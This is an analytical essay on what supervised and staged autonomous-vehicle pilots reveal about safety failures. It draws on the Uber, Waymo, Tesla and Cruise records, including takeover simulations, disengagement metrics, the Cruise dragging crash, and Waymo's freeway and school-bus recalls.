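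Uber already had evidence that phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy, then dismissed nine and retrained nine. It caught them by reviewing footage from cameras inside the cars, but it did this infrequently and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of the driver in Tempe before the crash.

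When Uber resumed testing that December, it had gone back to two people per car and installed cameras that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also stopped suppressing emergency braking, and it reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 miles per hour.

### Replaying the takeovers

Uber also replayed the crash with its software from September 2018. In the simulation, the newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. A company can use the same method, called counterfactual simulation, to study crashes that its drivers prevented. It takes the sensor data recorded up to a takeover and simulates what the software would have done next. This is the most direct way to find the failures that safety drivers masked.

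Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, applied it to all of Waymo's supervised driving around Phoenix in 2019. The paper covers 6.1 million miles with a safety driver, plus 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. For each takeover, Waymo:

1. ran the software version that had been in the car that day, since later versions had already learned from these events;
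2. checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else;
3. where it did, replaced the other party's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted; and
4. where the two still touched, estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The third step matters because other people respond to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian who doesn't intend to cross, and the safety driver takes over and speeds up again. The car behind never had to brake. If the simulation replayed that car's recorded path, the car would rear-end the slower simulated Waymo, although a real driver would probably have slowed down.

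Waymo counted 47 contacts of any kind, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. It classed 18 as actual and 29 as simulated, though two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been somewhat worse without the takeover.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions and driveways | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
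| Pedestrian or cyclist touches the Waymo | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

Safety drivers prevented 27 of 46 contacts, leaving out the one driverless collision, so m was about 41 percent and their presence made the cars look about 2.4 times safer. That factor is far below the twenty in the earlier example, mainly because a driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind at a red light. It was much higher for angled collisions.

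The safety drivers changed the mix of collisions as well as the number. Someone who saw only the actual contacts would have concluded that Waymo's main problem was its cars being rear-ended. The simulated contacts were also more serious, accounting for 13 of the 17 events with at least a 10 percent chance of injury.

They also include every case in which the Waymo moved into someone else's path or hit the vehicle ahead. Four times, the software would have turned right across a car that was trying to pass on the inside. Twice it would have moved sideways in front of a car in the next lane, and once it would have hit a car that cut in and braked hard. Other drivers behaved badly in most of these seven cases, but an engineer could still act on the right-turn pattern, which appears in none of the 18 actual events.

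These results can be trusted only so far, because a simulation cannot establish what another person would have done. In the head-on case, Waymo assumed that the wrong-way driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. It used a single predicted reaction for each situation, although real reactions vary, and Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that the errors go in both directions. Some simulated collisions might never have happened, and some takeovers that looked harmless might have prevented a collision with a distracted driver. The models of human reactions are also proprietary, so they are hard for outsiders to check.

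According to the paper, 6.1 million miles is also too few to support meaningful conclusions about how often the most severe crashes occur. None of the 47 events fell into the two highest severity classes. The published count covers only physical contact. If a safety driver took over to clear the way for a fire engine, the simulation would find no collision, and the event would not be counted.

### Why disengagement reports mislead

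Few outsiders could run such simulations, so many used California's disengagement reports to rank companies by miles driven between takeovers. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) call this measure crude in *Certified Control*, a paper on safer software design, but still read the short distances as a sign that the technology needed much more work.

Waymo's Phoenix results show how crude a measure the disengagement rate can be. Schwall and colleagues write that more than 99.9 percent of disengagements led to no simulated contact. In one year of driving, 27 takeovers prevented a simulated contact, or about one every 226,000 miles. If the 99.9 percent figure covers the same year, there were more than 27,000 disengagements in total, or at least one every 230 miles or so.

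Waymo counted every switch out of automated mode, including some that California's definition excludes. A figure under the state's rules would have fallen between the two, depending on which takeovers the company judged relevant to safety, and two companies could easily judge that differently.

Companies may also give their safety drivers different instructions. Suppose two companies' software makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles. Drivers told to take over at the first doubt might do so every 100 miles, while drivers told to wait until they are sure might do so every 1,000. The second company would appear ten times better on miles per takeover, although its software is no safer and its testing is more dangerous. Testing on quieter streets would also improve its figures without making the software safer. Publishing a ranking based on takeovers gives companies a reason to discourage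 the cautious ones that protect people during a pilot.

California's newer count includes only takeovers that respond to a system failure, so it may miss some that matter. In Tempe, the software recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip. It worked as Uber had designed it, but the design was inadequate. If the driver had looked up in time and braked, the company could have classed the takeover as a precaution.

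Uber left a similar judgement to its drivers. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the software. A driver who has just avoided a collision knows things that the logs do not show, but ten seconds is not long to classify the event while driving.

### Tesla takes out its monitors

Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, offers a messy before-and-after comparison. It opened in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The monitors sat in the passenger seat. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* explains that moving them out of the driver's seat made the system count as a higher level of automation, with new duties to report crashes.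 Monitors could still intervene, according to the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, but they had no steering wheel in front of them and so had fewer ways to prevent a crash than the driver in Tempe.

Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of the company, counted 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without among those Tesla reported to NHTSA through September. The newsletter gives no mileage for the period with monitors, but Fortune (2026) estimated it for the first 14 crashes.

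| Period | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, first months | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| First eight months of service | 14 | About 800,000 | About 57,000 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | Up to 83,000 |

On these figures, the cars crashed less often after the monitors left. Masking cannot explain that, because removing a person who catches mistakes should raise the crash rate or leave it unchanged. The software may have improved enough to more than offset the loss of the monitors, or the driverless cars may have had easier trips. The mileage figures also come from different sources, and two of the three are rough. The record does not show that Tesla's cars were safe enough to run without monitors, but it also shows no sharp increase in crashes, which we would expect if the monitors had been preventing many of them.

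Tesla reported three driverless crashes a month from May to July, but nine in August and six in September. The fleet was also growing, and NHTSA (2026) put it at about 1,000 vehicles by October. Without monthly mileage, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase came from extra driving, though Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles.

Comparisons with human drivers are weaker still. Fortune compared Tesla's early rate of one crash per 57,000 miles with the company's own benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for an average driver. But companies must report minor contacts that a human driver might never report. Schwall and colleagues cite a federal estimate that 60 percent of crashes involving only property damage go unreported to the police. Electrek tried to account for unreported crashes and still estimated that human drivers crash roughly once per 200,000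 miles, so Tesla's early rate looks poor on either figure.

People also continued to drive some of the cars remotely after the monitors left. A remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, including three since the cars went driverless on January 22. This goes further than the remote assistance that Waymo's staff provide. In four of the five crashes, the car had already stopped or could not proceed by itself. Motorhead found no such crash among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Remote driving can mask faults just as a safety driver can. If the remote driver avoids a crash, a car that needed help completes its trip and the public does not learn about the problem.

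The latest stage shows that having a driver in the car can also make software look worse. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, started carrying passengers in Austin in September 2026. Within two months the model had been in eight crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four happened in driverless service at about 5 miles per hour or less, while both crashes with injuries happened in high-speed trials with a test driver, according to *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report from Webtekno. The test drivers had the more dangerous assignment, so the injuries are weak evidence of whether a driver made the car safer.

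Crash reports also leave out dangerous driving that causes no harm. In October, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is three videos, and the agency's summary lists no crashes or injuries. If the monitors in the passenger seat saw the same speeding in 2025, the public crash record would not show it.

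## What did Cruise's driverless pilot show before it expanded?

When Cruise applied in November 2021 to charge for driverless rides, it had already removed the safety drivers from some of its San Francisco cars. No one on board could hide those cars' faults by taking over, and many of the faults were visible from the street.

The California Public Utilities Commission approved Cruise's application on June 2, 2022, in *Resolution TL-19137*. Cruise planned to start with up to 30 electric cars on selected streets outside the dense downtown core. The limits on hours, speed and weather were the same as in its February permit for rides with a safety driver, so the cars would run only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The commission's staff found Cruise's safety plan reasonable under these limits, but wrote that it "may be insufficient if its deployment scale and scope change".

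The staff had little evidence. The companies in the state's passenger pilots had together driven fewer than 2 million miles in passenger service, and Cruise accounted for less than 1 percent of that, or under 20,000 miles. The staff acknowledged that they could not yet weigh the cars' safety benefits against their risks.

Cruise would need approval to change its hours, streets, speeds or weather limits. San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles wanted Cruise to need approval to run more than 30 cars as well. The commission agreed that fleet size could affect safety, but pointed out that its rules did not require a filing to add vehicles.

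### What was on record by June 2022

San Francisco first objected to where the cars stopped for passengers. In SFMTA's *Comments on Cruise Application for Driverless Deployment Permit* (2021), the city's transport agency and its partners reviewed two videos that Cruise had released. All 14 pick-ups and drop-offs took place in a travel lane, sometimes near an empty loading zone. Human drivers also stop in travel lanes, and the city had ticketed them for it more than 80,000 times in recent years. But Cruise argued that its stops were legal, which made them a design choice that would be repeated more often as it added cars.

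Two weeks before the vote, the city reported three new incidents in SFMTA's *San Francisco’s Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC’s Application* (2022):

- On April 1, police stopped a driverless Cruise car that had no headlights on.
- On April 5, at about 4 a.m., a fire engine on its way to a three-alarm fire moved into the opposite lane to pass a garbage truck. A driverless Cruise car coming the other way stopped beside the truck and did not reverse. The engine could not get through until the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved it.
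- On April 30, a driverless Cruise car stopped at a junction where a crew was repairing rail signals. It blocked the only open through lane for about five minutes, and the crew had no way to reach anyone at Cruise.

The second incident matters most for what came later. The car had stopped, which its designers considered cautious, and the fire crew arrived late at a fire that injured people and damaged property. The city concluded that stopping "is not always the appropriate way" to reach a minimal risk condition. It also warned that with a much larger fleet, odd behavior of this kind would be more likely to lead to serious injury or death.

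The city supported starting at night, when fewer people would be exposed to the remaining hazards, and said Cruise's car generally drove cautiously and obeyed the law. Cruise met city officials about the headlights and showed them the car's video, so this may be a fault that the pilot revealed and Cruise fixed. The fire department had also asked for a meeting about the blocked fire engine, but it had not taken place by May 19.

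On the evening of May 18, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes, according to internal documents described in WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022). Staff could not see where the cars were, talk to riders or remotely move stopped cars out of the way. According to the internal account, the cars sat in the street, but Cruise said they had been able to move over using their fallback systems.

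That month a self-described Cruise employee wrote to the commission. *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems* (Stumpf, 2022) quotes the letter's claim that cars were becoming stranded "with regularity", alone or in clusters, and might be blocking emergency vehicles. According to the letter, the fallback systems had also failed in some cases, and the cars blocked their lanes until a tow truck came. The tipster added that employees generally did not think the service was ready for the public but were afraid to admit it because of what leaders and investors expected.

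An anonymous letter is weak evidence of what a whole workforce believed, but its claim about stranded cars was easier to check. The commission had the letter nearly two weeks before it voted. WIRED asked whether the commission had considered the letter before approving the permit, and got no answer.

On June 28, less than four weeks after the vote, nearly 60 Cruise cars lost contact with a company server and stalled across the city over a 90-minute period. As many as 20 of them jammed part of downtown. Cruise's application had listed 30 cars, and twice that many may have stalled because the company still held its testing permits. The whole fleet had already lost contact with Cruise before the new permit took effect. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist who had ridden in the cars, told WIRED that companies that scale up meet "all sorts of things that didn't happen at a smaller scale". That is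 often true, but these stalls repeated an earlier failure.

### More cars, more blocked fire engines

Cruise's trouble with fire crews grew in 2023. *San Francisco Officials Detail Self-Driving Car ‘Mayhem’ in Letter to State* (Ionescu, 2023) reported that firefighters smashed the window of a driverless Cruise car after it drove into an active fire scene. When Cruise asked to expand its service, SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023) reminded the commission that the city had reported a blocked fire engine the year before.

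By late June the fire chief had counted 39 cases that year of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews, according to SFist (2023). By early August the department had 55 reports, according to a later SFist article (2023). That is about 1.6 a week up to late June and 2.5 a week afterwards. The figures cover Waymo's cars as well as Cruise's.

The increase does not show that the driving got worse. Mission Local (2023) linked the surge in reports to the companies' growing activity. It also found that in June the fire department had stopped filing the reports as "unusual occurrences" and created a separate form for them, which may have encouraged firefighters to report more. Nobody can calculate a rate per mile without knowing how many miles the cars drove near emergencies, but a fire crew that cannot get out of its station has the same problem whatever the rate.

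San Francisco officials also knew of almost 600 unexpected stops by driverless cars since the cars first appeared. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023), they said this was probably a fraction of the true number, because neither company disclosed its own count.

The fire department's reports fall into two kinds: stops that obstructed crews on the way to an emergency, and driving that intruded on crews already at work. The first kind had been on record since April 2022, and the commission had a written description of it before granting the permit, but the problem persisted. There is less evidence that the pilot revealed the second kind. The city's filings of 2021 and 2022 describe no car driving into a fire scene, and a small fleet working at night on selected streets would not have encountered many fires. However, the commission had heard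 from the fire department about both kinds by the time it voted in August 2023 to let both companies expand.

Ten Cruise cars also failed together in the North Beach neighbourhood that month, and in a letter to federal regulators the City and County of San Francisco (2023) asked what the cars would do during a power cut or a natural disaster. Another Cruise car drove into fresh paving the same month and got stuck in the wet concrete. The 2022 incident at the rail works was only a loose precedent, because that car had only stopped beside a work site.

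On August 17 a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on its way to an emergency, and the passenger went to hospital. According to Fortune (2023), Cruise said its car had entered the junction on a green light and the truck had struck it. In a legal filing, the City and County of San Francisco said the car had failed to yield to a vehicle with its lights and sirens on, which state law requires it to do. Both accounts can be true, because a car must yield to an emergency vehicle even on a green light.

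This failure was almost the reverse of the one in April 2022, when the car stopped for a fire engine but in the wrong place. Teaching the software to get out of a fire engine's way on a narrow street would not necessarily have prevented a collision at a junction. The public record does not show whether Cruise's cars had failed to yield at junctions during the pilot. Within days, Cruise agreed to halve its San Francisco fleet (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*).

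By the autumn, the city's emergency department had begun sending the companies the locations of active fires and a distance to keep, and both companies had reported changes to their software. In late October, more than 18 months after a robotaxi first blocked a fire engine, the county's transport authority, SFCTA (2023), said it was too early to know whether any of these measures had worked.

### The crash of October 2, 2023

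At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street side by side in downtown San Francisco. The first permit would not have allowed paid rides at that hour or, probably, in that place. The timings below come from an analysis that Cruise commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy, and later published (Cruise, 2024).

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
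|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian steps into the far crosswalk against the signal and crosses the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | She pauses in the next lane, in front of the Nissan |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
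| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| +5.8 | The software detects a fault in the wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The second movement was a response Cruise had designed. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop, in which the car stays where it is, and an "outermost lane stop", in which it pulls over to the edge of the road, away from traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software inferred from where it had last tracked the other party.

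Here the software got the woman's position wrong. She was lying low in front of the car, and its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and pulled the car over. It had also stopped classifying her as a person, but Exponent's analysis for Cruise found that this made no difference to the response, because the software treated any small object it hit as a possible person.

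A second error then made the car move, even though it was already in the outermost lane and had no need to. The stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

The car reached 7.7 miles per hour as it dragged her. It was programmed to travel up to 100 feet, according to Luu's published notes on the investigation. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against her leg, and the software attributed this to a faulty speed sensor. It never recognised that someone was underneath.

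Remote assistance did not prevent the dragging either. Staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so nobody could have assessed the scene first. He argues that a safety driver on board could have prevented the dragging.

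Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part over what the company had told it about the drag.

### Cruise's defence

The Nissan's driver caused the first impact and fled. Without that collision, the pedestrian would not have been in the Cruise car's path. Police found the Nissan driver most at fault, though they also cited the pedestrian.

Exponent's analysis for Cruise also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Drivers typically need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect, and she was in the lane for less than 0.8 seconds. Koopman replies that the car could have avoided her if it had reacted at once. But Exponent calculated that the car would have had to command braking the moment she landed, leaving its software no time to recognise the hazard.

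Koopman's criticism of the earlier seconds is stronger. The Cruise car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be gone before it arrived. Its predictions for her and the Nissan then implied a collision between them, but the software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's path. After the Nissan hit her in plain view of the cameras, the Cruise car kept its speed. Some human drivers would have braked at that point, and even a little braking might have made the second impact less severe.

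None of this excuses dragging the pedestrian, because Exponent itself found that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise also argued that its cars crashed less often than human drivers, and it described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. That total covers all of its driving, so the masking described earlier may partly explain the low injury rate. One injury is also too few to support a comparison. If such injuries occur independently, one in 5 million miles is consistent with a true rate between about one in 900,000 miles and one in 200 million. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

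The car that held up the fire engine in April 2022 would not appear in a collision record at all, because it hit nothing.

### Could the pilot have given warning?

Nothing on record suggests that a Cruise car had dragged anyone before. Cruise estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. If each of the 30 cars in the first permit had driven 80 miles a night, the fleet would have covered about 880,000 miles a year. At that rate, one such collision would be expected every 11 to 114 years, which is too rare for a pilot of that size to observe. At the same mileage per car, the 950 vehicles that Cruise recalled in November 2023 would have one every four months to three and a half years.

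Cruise had built its cars to respond to trouble with a preset manoeuvre, assuming that completing it would leave everyone safer. In April 2022 a car held up a fire engine by stopping, and in October 2023 another dragged a woman along the road while pulling over. Both cars carried out the manoeuvre without establishing who was nearby and what it would do to them. The city had described that weakness in writing before the first permit. Described this way, the failure was known before Cruise expanded and remained afterwards.

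A serious objection to that verdict is that an engineer who read the city's complaint in 2022 could reasonably have concluded that the cars should clear the lane faster, which makes them more dangerous to someone trapped underneath. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded cars may have pushed Cruise towards quick pull-overs, though he has no internal document to support this. If he is right, the pilot did give a warning, and Cruise's response to it made the later injury worse.

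So the warning was useful only to someone who read it as a problem with preset fallbacks in general. That reading was specific enough to suggest a rule that a car which has just hit something should stay still until a person has looked, which is close to what Koopman recommends. The recall moved partway toward that rule. Cruise told NHTSA that its software could pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, particularly if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car.

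Engineers could have found that defect without millions of miles on public roads, by laying a dummy in front of a car on a closed track and watching what the car did after hitting it. The pilot's role would have been to give them a reason to run that test.

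## Did Waymo's slower expansion catch failures earlier?

Cruise went from its first permit for paid driverless rides to a recall of 950 cars in about 17 months. Waymo took more than six years to go from its first driverless test rides to a driverless fleet about half that size. If expanding slowly in stages catches faults while few people are exposed to them, it should have done so at Waymo.

### From Chandler to 15 metro areas

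Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. It tested with safety drivers for eight years before inviting members of the public to ride regularly, starting in Chandler and other suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona.

| Date | Step | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Early riders join in April, with safety drivers; driverless tests start in Chandler in November | About 600, including 500 on order |
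| October 2020 | Driverless service opens to the public around Chandler | About 600 in all |
| January 2024 | Employees start riding driverless cars on Phoenix freeways | 444 |
| June 2024 | San Francisco service opens to everyone | 672 |
| March to June 2025 | Service starts in Austin and Atlanta | About 1,500 |
| November 2025 | Public freeway rides start | 3,067 |
| November 2026 | Service in 15 metro areas | 4,488 |

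The figures for 2024, November 2025 and November 2026 come from recalls, which cover only cars that can run without a driver. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the November 2026 figure. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) gives the number of metro areas and adds that five of them had freeway service.

Waymo expanded slowly until around 2024. In the next three years its driverless fleet grew tenfold, and a headline in Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) refers to reported plans for 20,000 vehicles. But Waymo still tried new conditions on a small group first. Its employees rode on freeways without a driver for nearly two years before paying passengers did.

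### Faults that Waymo fixed

On December 11, 2023, a driverless Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle across two lanes. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had mispredicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions. Waymo started installing a fix nine days later, finished by January 12, and then recalled the software on 444 vehicles. A recall of this kind is mostly a formal notice to NHTSA, because Waymo owns the cars and updates them itself, often before it files the notice.

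In May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a utility pole at 8 miles per hour while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. The software had underestimated the damage from hitting a pole, and the stored map showed no hard edge between the pole and the roadway. Waymo corrected both within weeks and recalled 672 vehicles.

Waymo took longer to stop its cars from hitting gates and chains. They hit these and similar barriers 16 times between December 2022 and late 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and Waymo finished installing the software fix in December 2024, two years after the first collision. In May 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 1,212 vehicles.

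The pickup and the pole are clear cases of "seen and fixed". The gates are too, although the fleet kept growing while Waymo worked on them. None of the five later recalls described below concerns any of these faults, so staging at least partly worked. Waymo found errors that thousands of cars would otherwise have shared, and the damage, two dented vehicles and a damaged pole, was small.

In all three cases, though, a car hit something. A collision causes damage and usually leads to a report to NHTSA, so the company learns of it even if nobody was looking for that kind of fault. Waymo has had more trouble with failures in which a car went where it should not have but hit nothing.

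### Closed lanes

In May 2021 a passenger in Chandler filmed his driverless minivan getting stuck beside a lane closed with traffic cones. The van blocked the road, then drove off when a roadside crew arrived to retrieve it. Waymo said afterwards that its remote staff had given it incorrect guidance.

This is a weak precedent for what happened on freeways five years later, because stopping for cones is the opposite mistake from driving between them. Engineers could still have learned from it that the software struggled with temporary road layouts and that help from a remote assistant could make matters worse.

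Waymo's cars had driven on California highways for years before public rides began there in November 2025, according to a spokesperson quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). No public count shows how often those cars came across a closed lane or tried to enter one. The fault may have been present but masked because safety drivers steered the cars back out of work zones, or it may not have been observable at that scale because the cars rarely met one. Waymo could find out which by replaying the takeovers that happened near cones, but people outside the company can't tell.

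The record becomes much clearer in April 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 16 | Waymo starts installing new software |
| June 25 | Cars start returning to freeways |
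| June 29 | All driverless-capable cars have the new software |
| October 1 to November 6 | Cars enter closed lanes in eight incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo makes an update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter lanes closed with cones |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars driverless Waymos from freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall for closed lanes |

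The events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted and later amended. The autumn counts come from the second recall, as Rivers reported them and Wilkins (2026) quoted them in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to planned closures. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* describes this as a suspension in Phoenix. The restriction was a reasonable response to cars missing ramp signs, but better information about planned closures does not help a car recognise what a row of cones means. A month later, Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove in between the cones at a work zone. Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard over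 staying out of it.

The filing dates the affected systems back to March 2022, which suggests that Waymo did not blame a recent software release. It also means that the problems in Phoenix were a warning about the whole fleet, although the cars made different mistakes in April and May.

The June remedy went further. Waymo changed the software to recognise freeway work zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered one anyway. When Waymo first filed the recall with NHTSA on June 17, it said only that the remedy would improve performance around work zones. In the July version, Waymo explained what it had changed but not how it had tested the changes.

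Cars were back on freeways within nine days of the first update. The autumn list starts on October 1, about 14 weeks after that return, but the quiet summer in between was weak evidence that the fix had worked. In the roughly 27 weeks between the start of public freeway service and the May restriction, the dated incidents fell on only three days. If such days came at random and Waymo had fixed nothing, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance of going 14 weeks without one. Bringing that chance down to one in twenty would have taken about six months without an incident. The estimate is rough, because Waymo also mentioned "other events" without dating them, and the number of freeway trips was changing. If there were more incident days before the fix, the quiet summer would be better evidence.

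Waymo could not have waited six months for every fix, but it could have tested fixes off public roads. Engineers can recreate the May 18 cone layout on a closed track, vary the spacing, and run the new software through it hundreds of times. They can also test the software on the sensor recordings from the seven cars. If Waymo did both, the layouts it tried were evidently not varied enough.

California acted after two freeway incidents. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder. The DMV called driverless freeway operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrective measures had not stopped the incursions. By then Waymo had also made its November 6 update, and three more of its cars had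 entered coned-off lanes on November 9.

Waymo replied that the Burlingame incident involved no collision or injury, and Potter quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They probably were rare relative to all the miles its cars drive, but "isolated" is hard to defend for a fault that Waymo had named in a recall five months earlier and declared fixed across the fleet. This is the clearest example so far of a company seeing a failure and still having it when operations moved ahead, although here Waymo was restarting service rather than entering a new city.

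The company then stopped freeway rides in all five markets, including those outside California, and kept testing there with people behind the wheel. For now, the remedy in the second recall is to keep driverless cars off freeways. Rivers points out that Waymo did something similar in a recall that spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect, which was that cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Keeping a system out of the conditions in which it fails is the most dependable fix because it doesn't require the new software to work, though it also reverses a stage of the rollout.

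Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo filed another recall the same day over junctions where a person directs traffic. The cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. By then Waymo had spent a year working on a similar problem with school buses.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and pulls in the arm. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, passing close to children who were getting off. Video of this reached the press, and NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100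 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week, investigators thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release dated August 20, 2025. Its cars were already programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drive it on to clear the road.

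Each of the two parts may have been harmless on its own, but Waymo created the failure by changing one of them on a fleet that had already passed all the earlier stages. Staging by city or road type does not protect against this, because a software release can reach every city within weeks. The release itself has to go out in stages, with someone watching how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo's monitoring picked up a case on September 22, about a week after the August software went out widely, but the company did not decide on a fix until October 30.

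Waymo installed the fix on the affected cars between November 5 and November 17. The recall followed on December 10 and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

In a letter that NHTSA published in its investigation file, the Austin school district gave a longer list of 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo drove on moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Five of the 19 happened after Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which did not reach the last cars until November 17.

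That explanation does not apply to a December 1 violation in Austin, which happened two weeks after the last update, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Four days later, Waymo still said it believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

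Waymo could have tested the fix quickly around Austin's school buses. At 1.5 violations a week, two full weeks of school without one would have been fairly strong evidence that the fix worked, since there was only about a 5 percent chance of that happening if it had done nothing. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could show that the cars would obey the law. Stopping would have protected the children but ended this test. Waymo could have used a school bus on a closed track instead.

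On January 12, 2026, at 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Two days later the school district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

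On January 12, the car stopped correctly and requested guidance, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer and it drove on. Safety drivers and remote assistants usually hide the software's mistakes, but here the assistant caused a mistake that better perception would not have prevented. The November fix made the car less likely to drive on without remote guidance, but it could not protect against wrong guidance. Remote staff had also given bad guidance to the Chandler minivan almost five years earlier.

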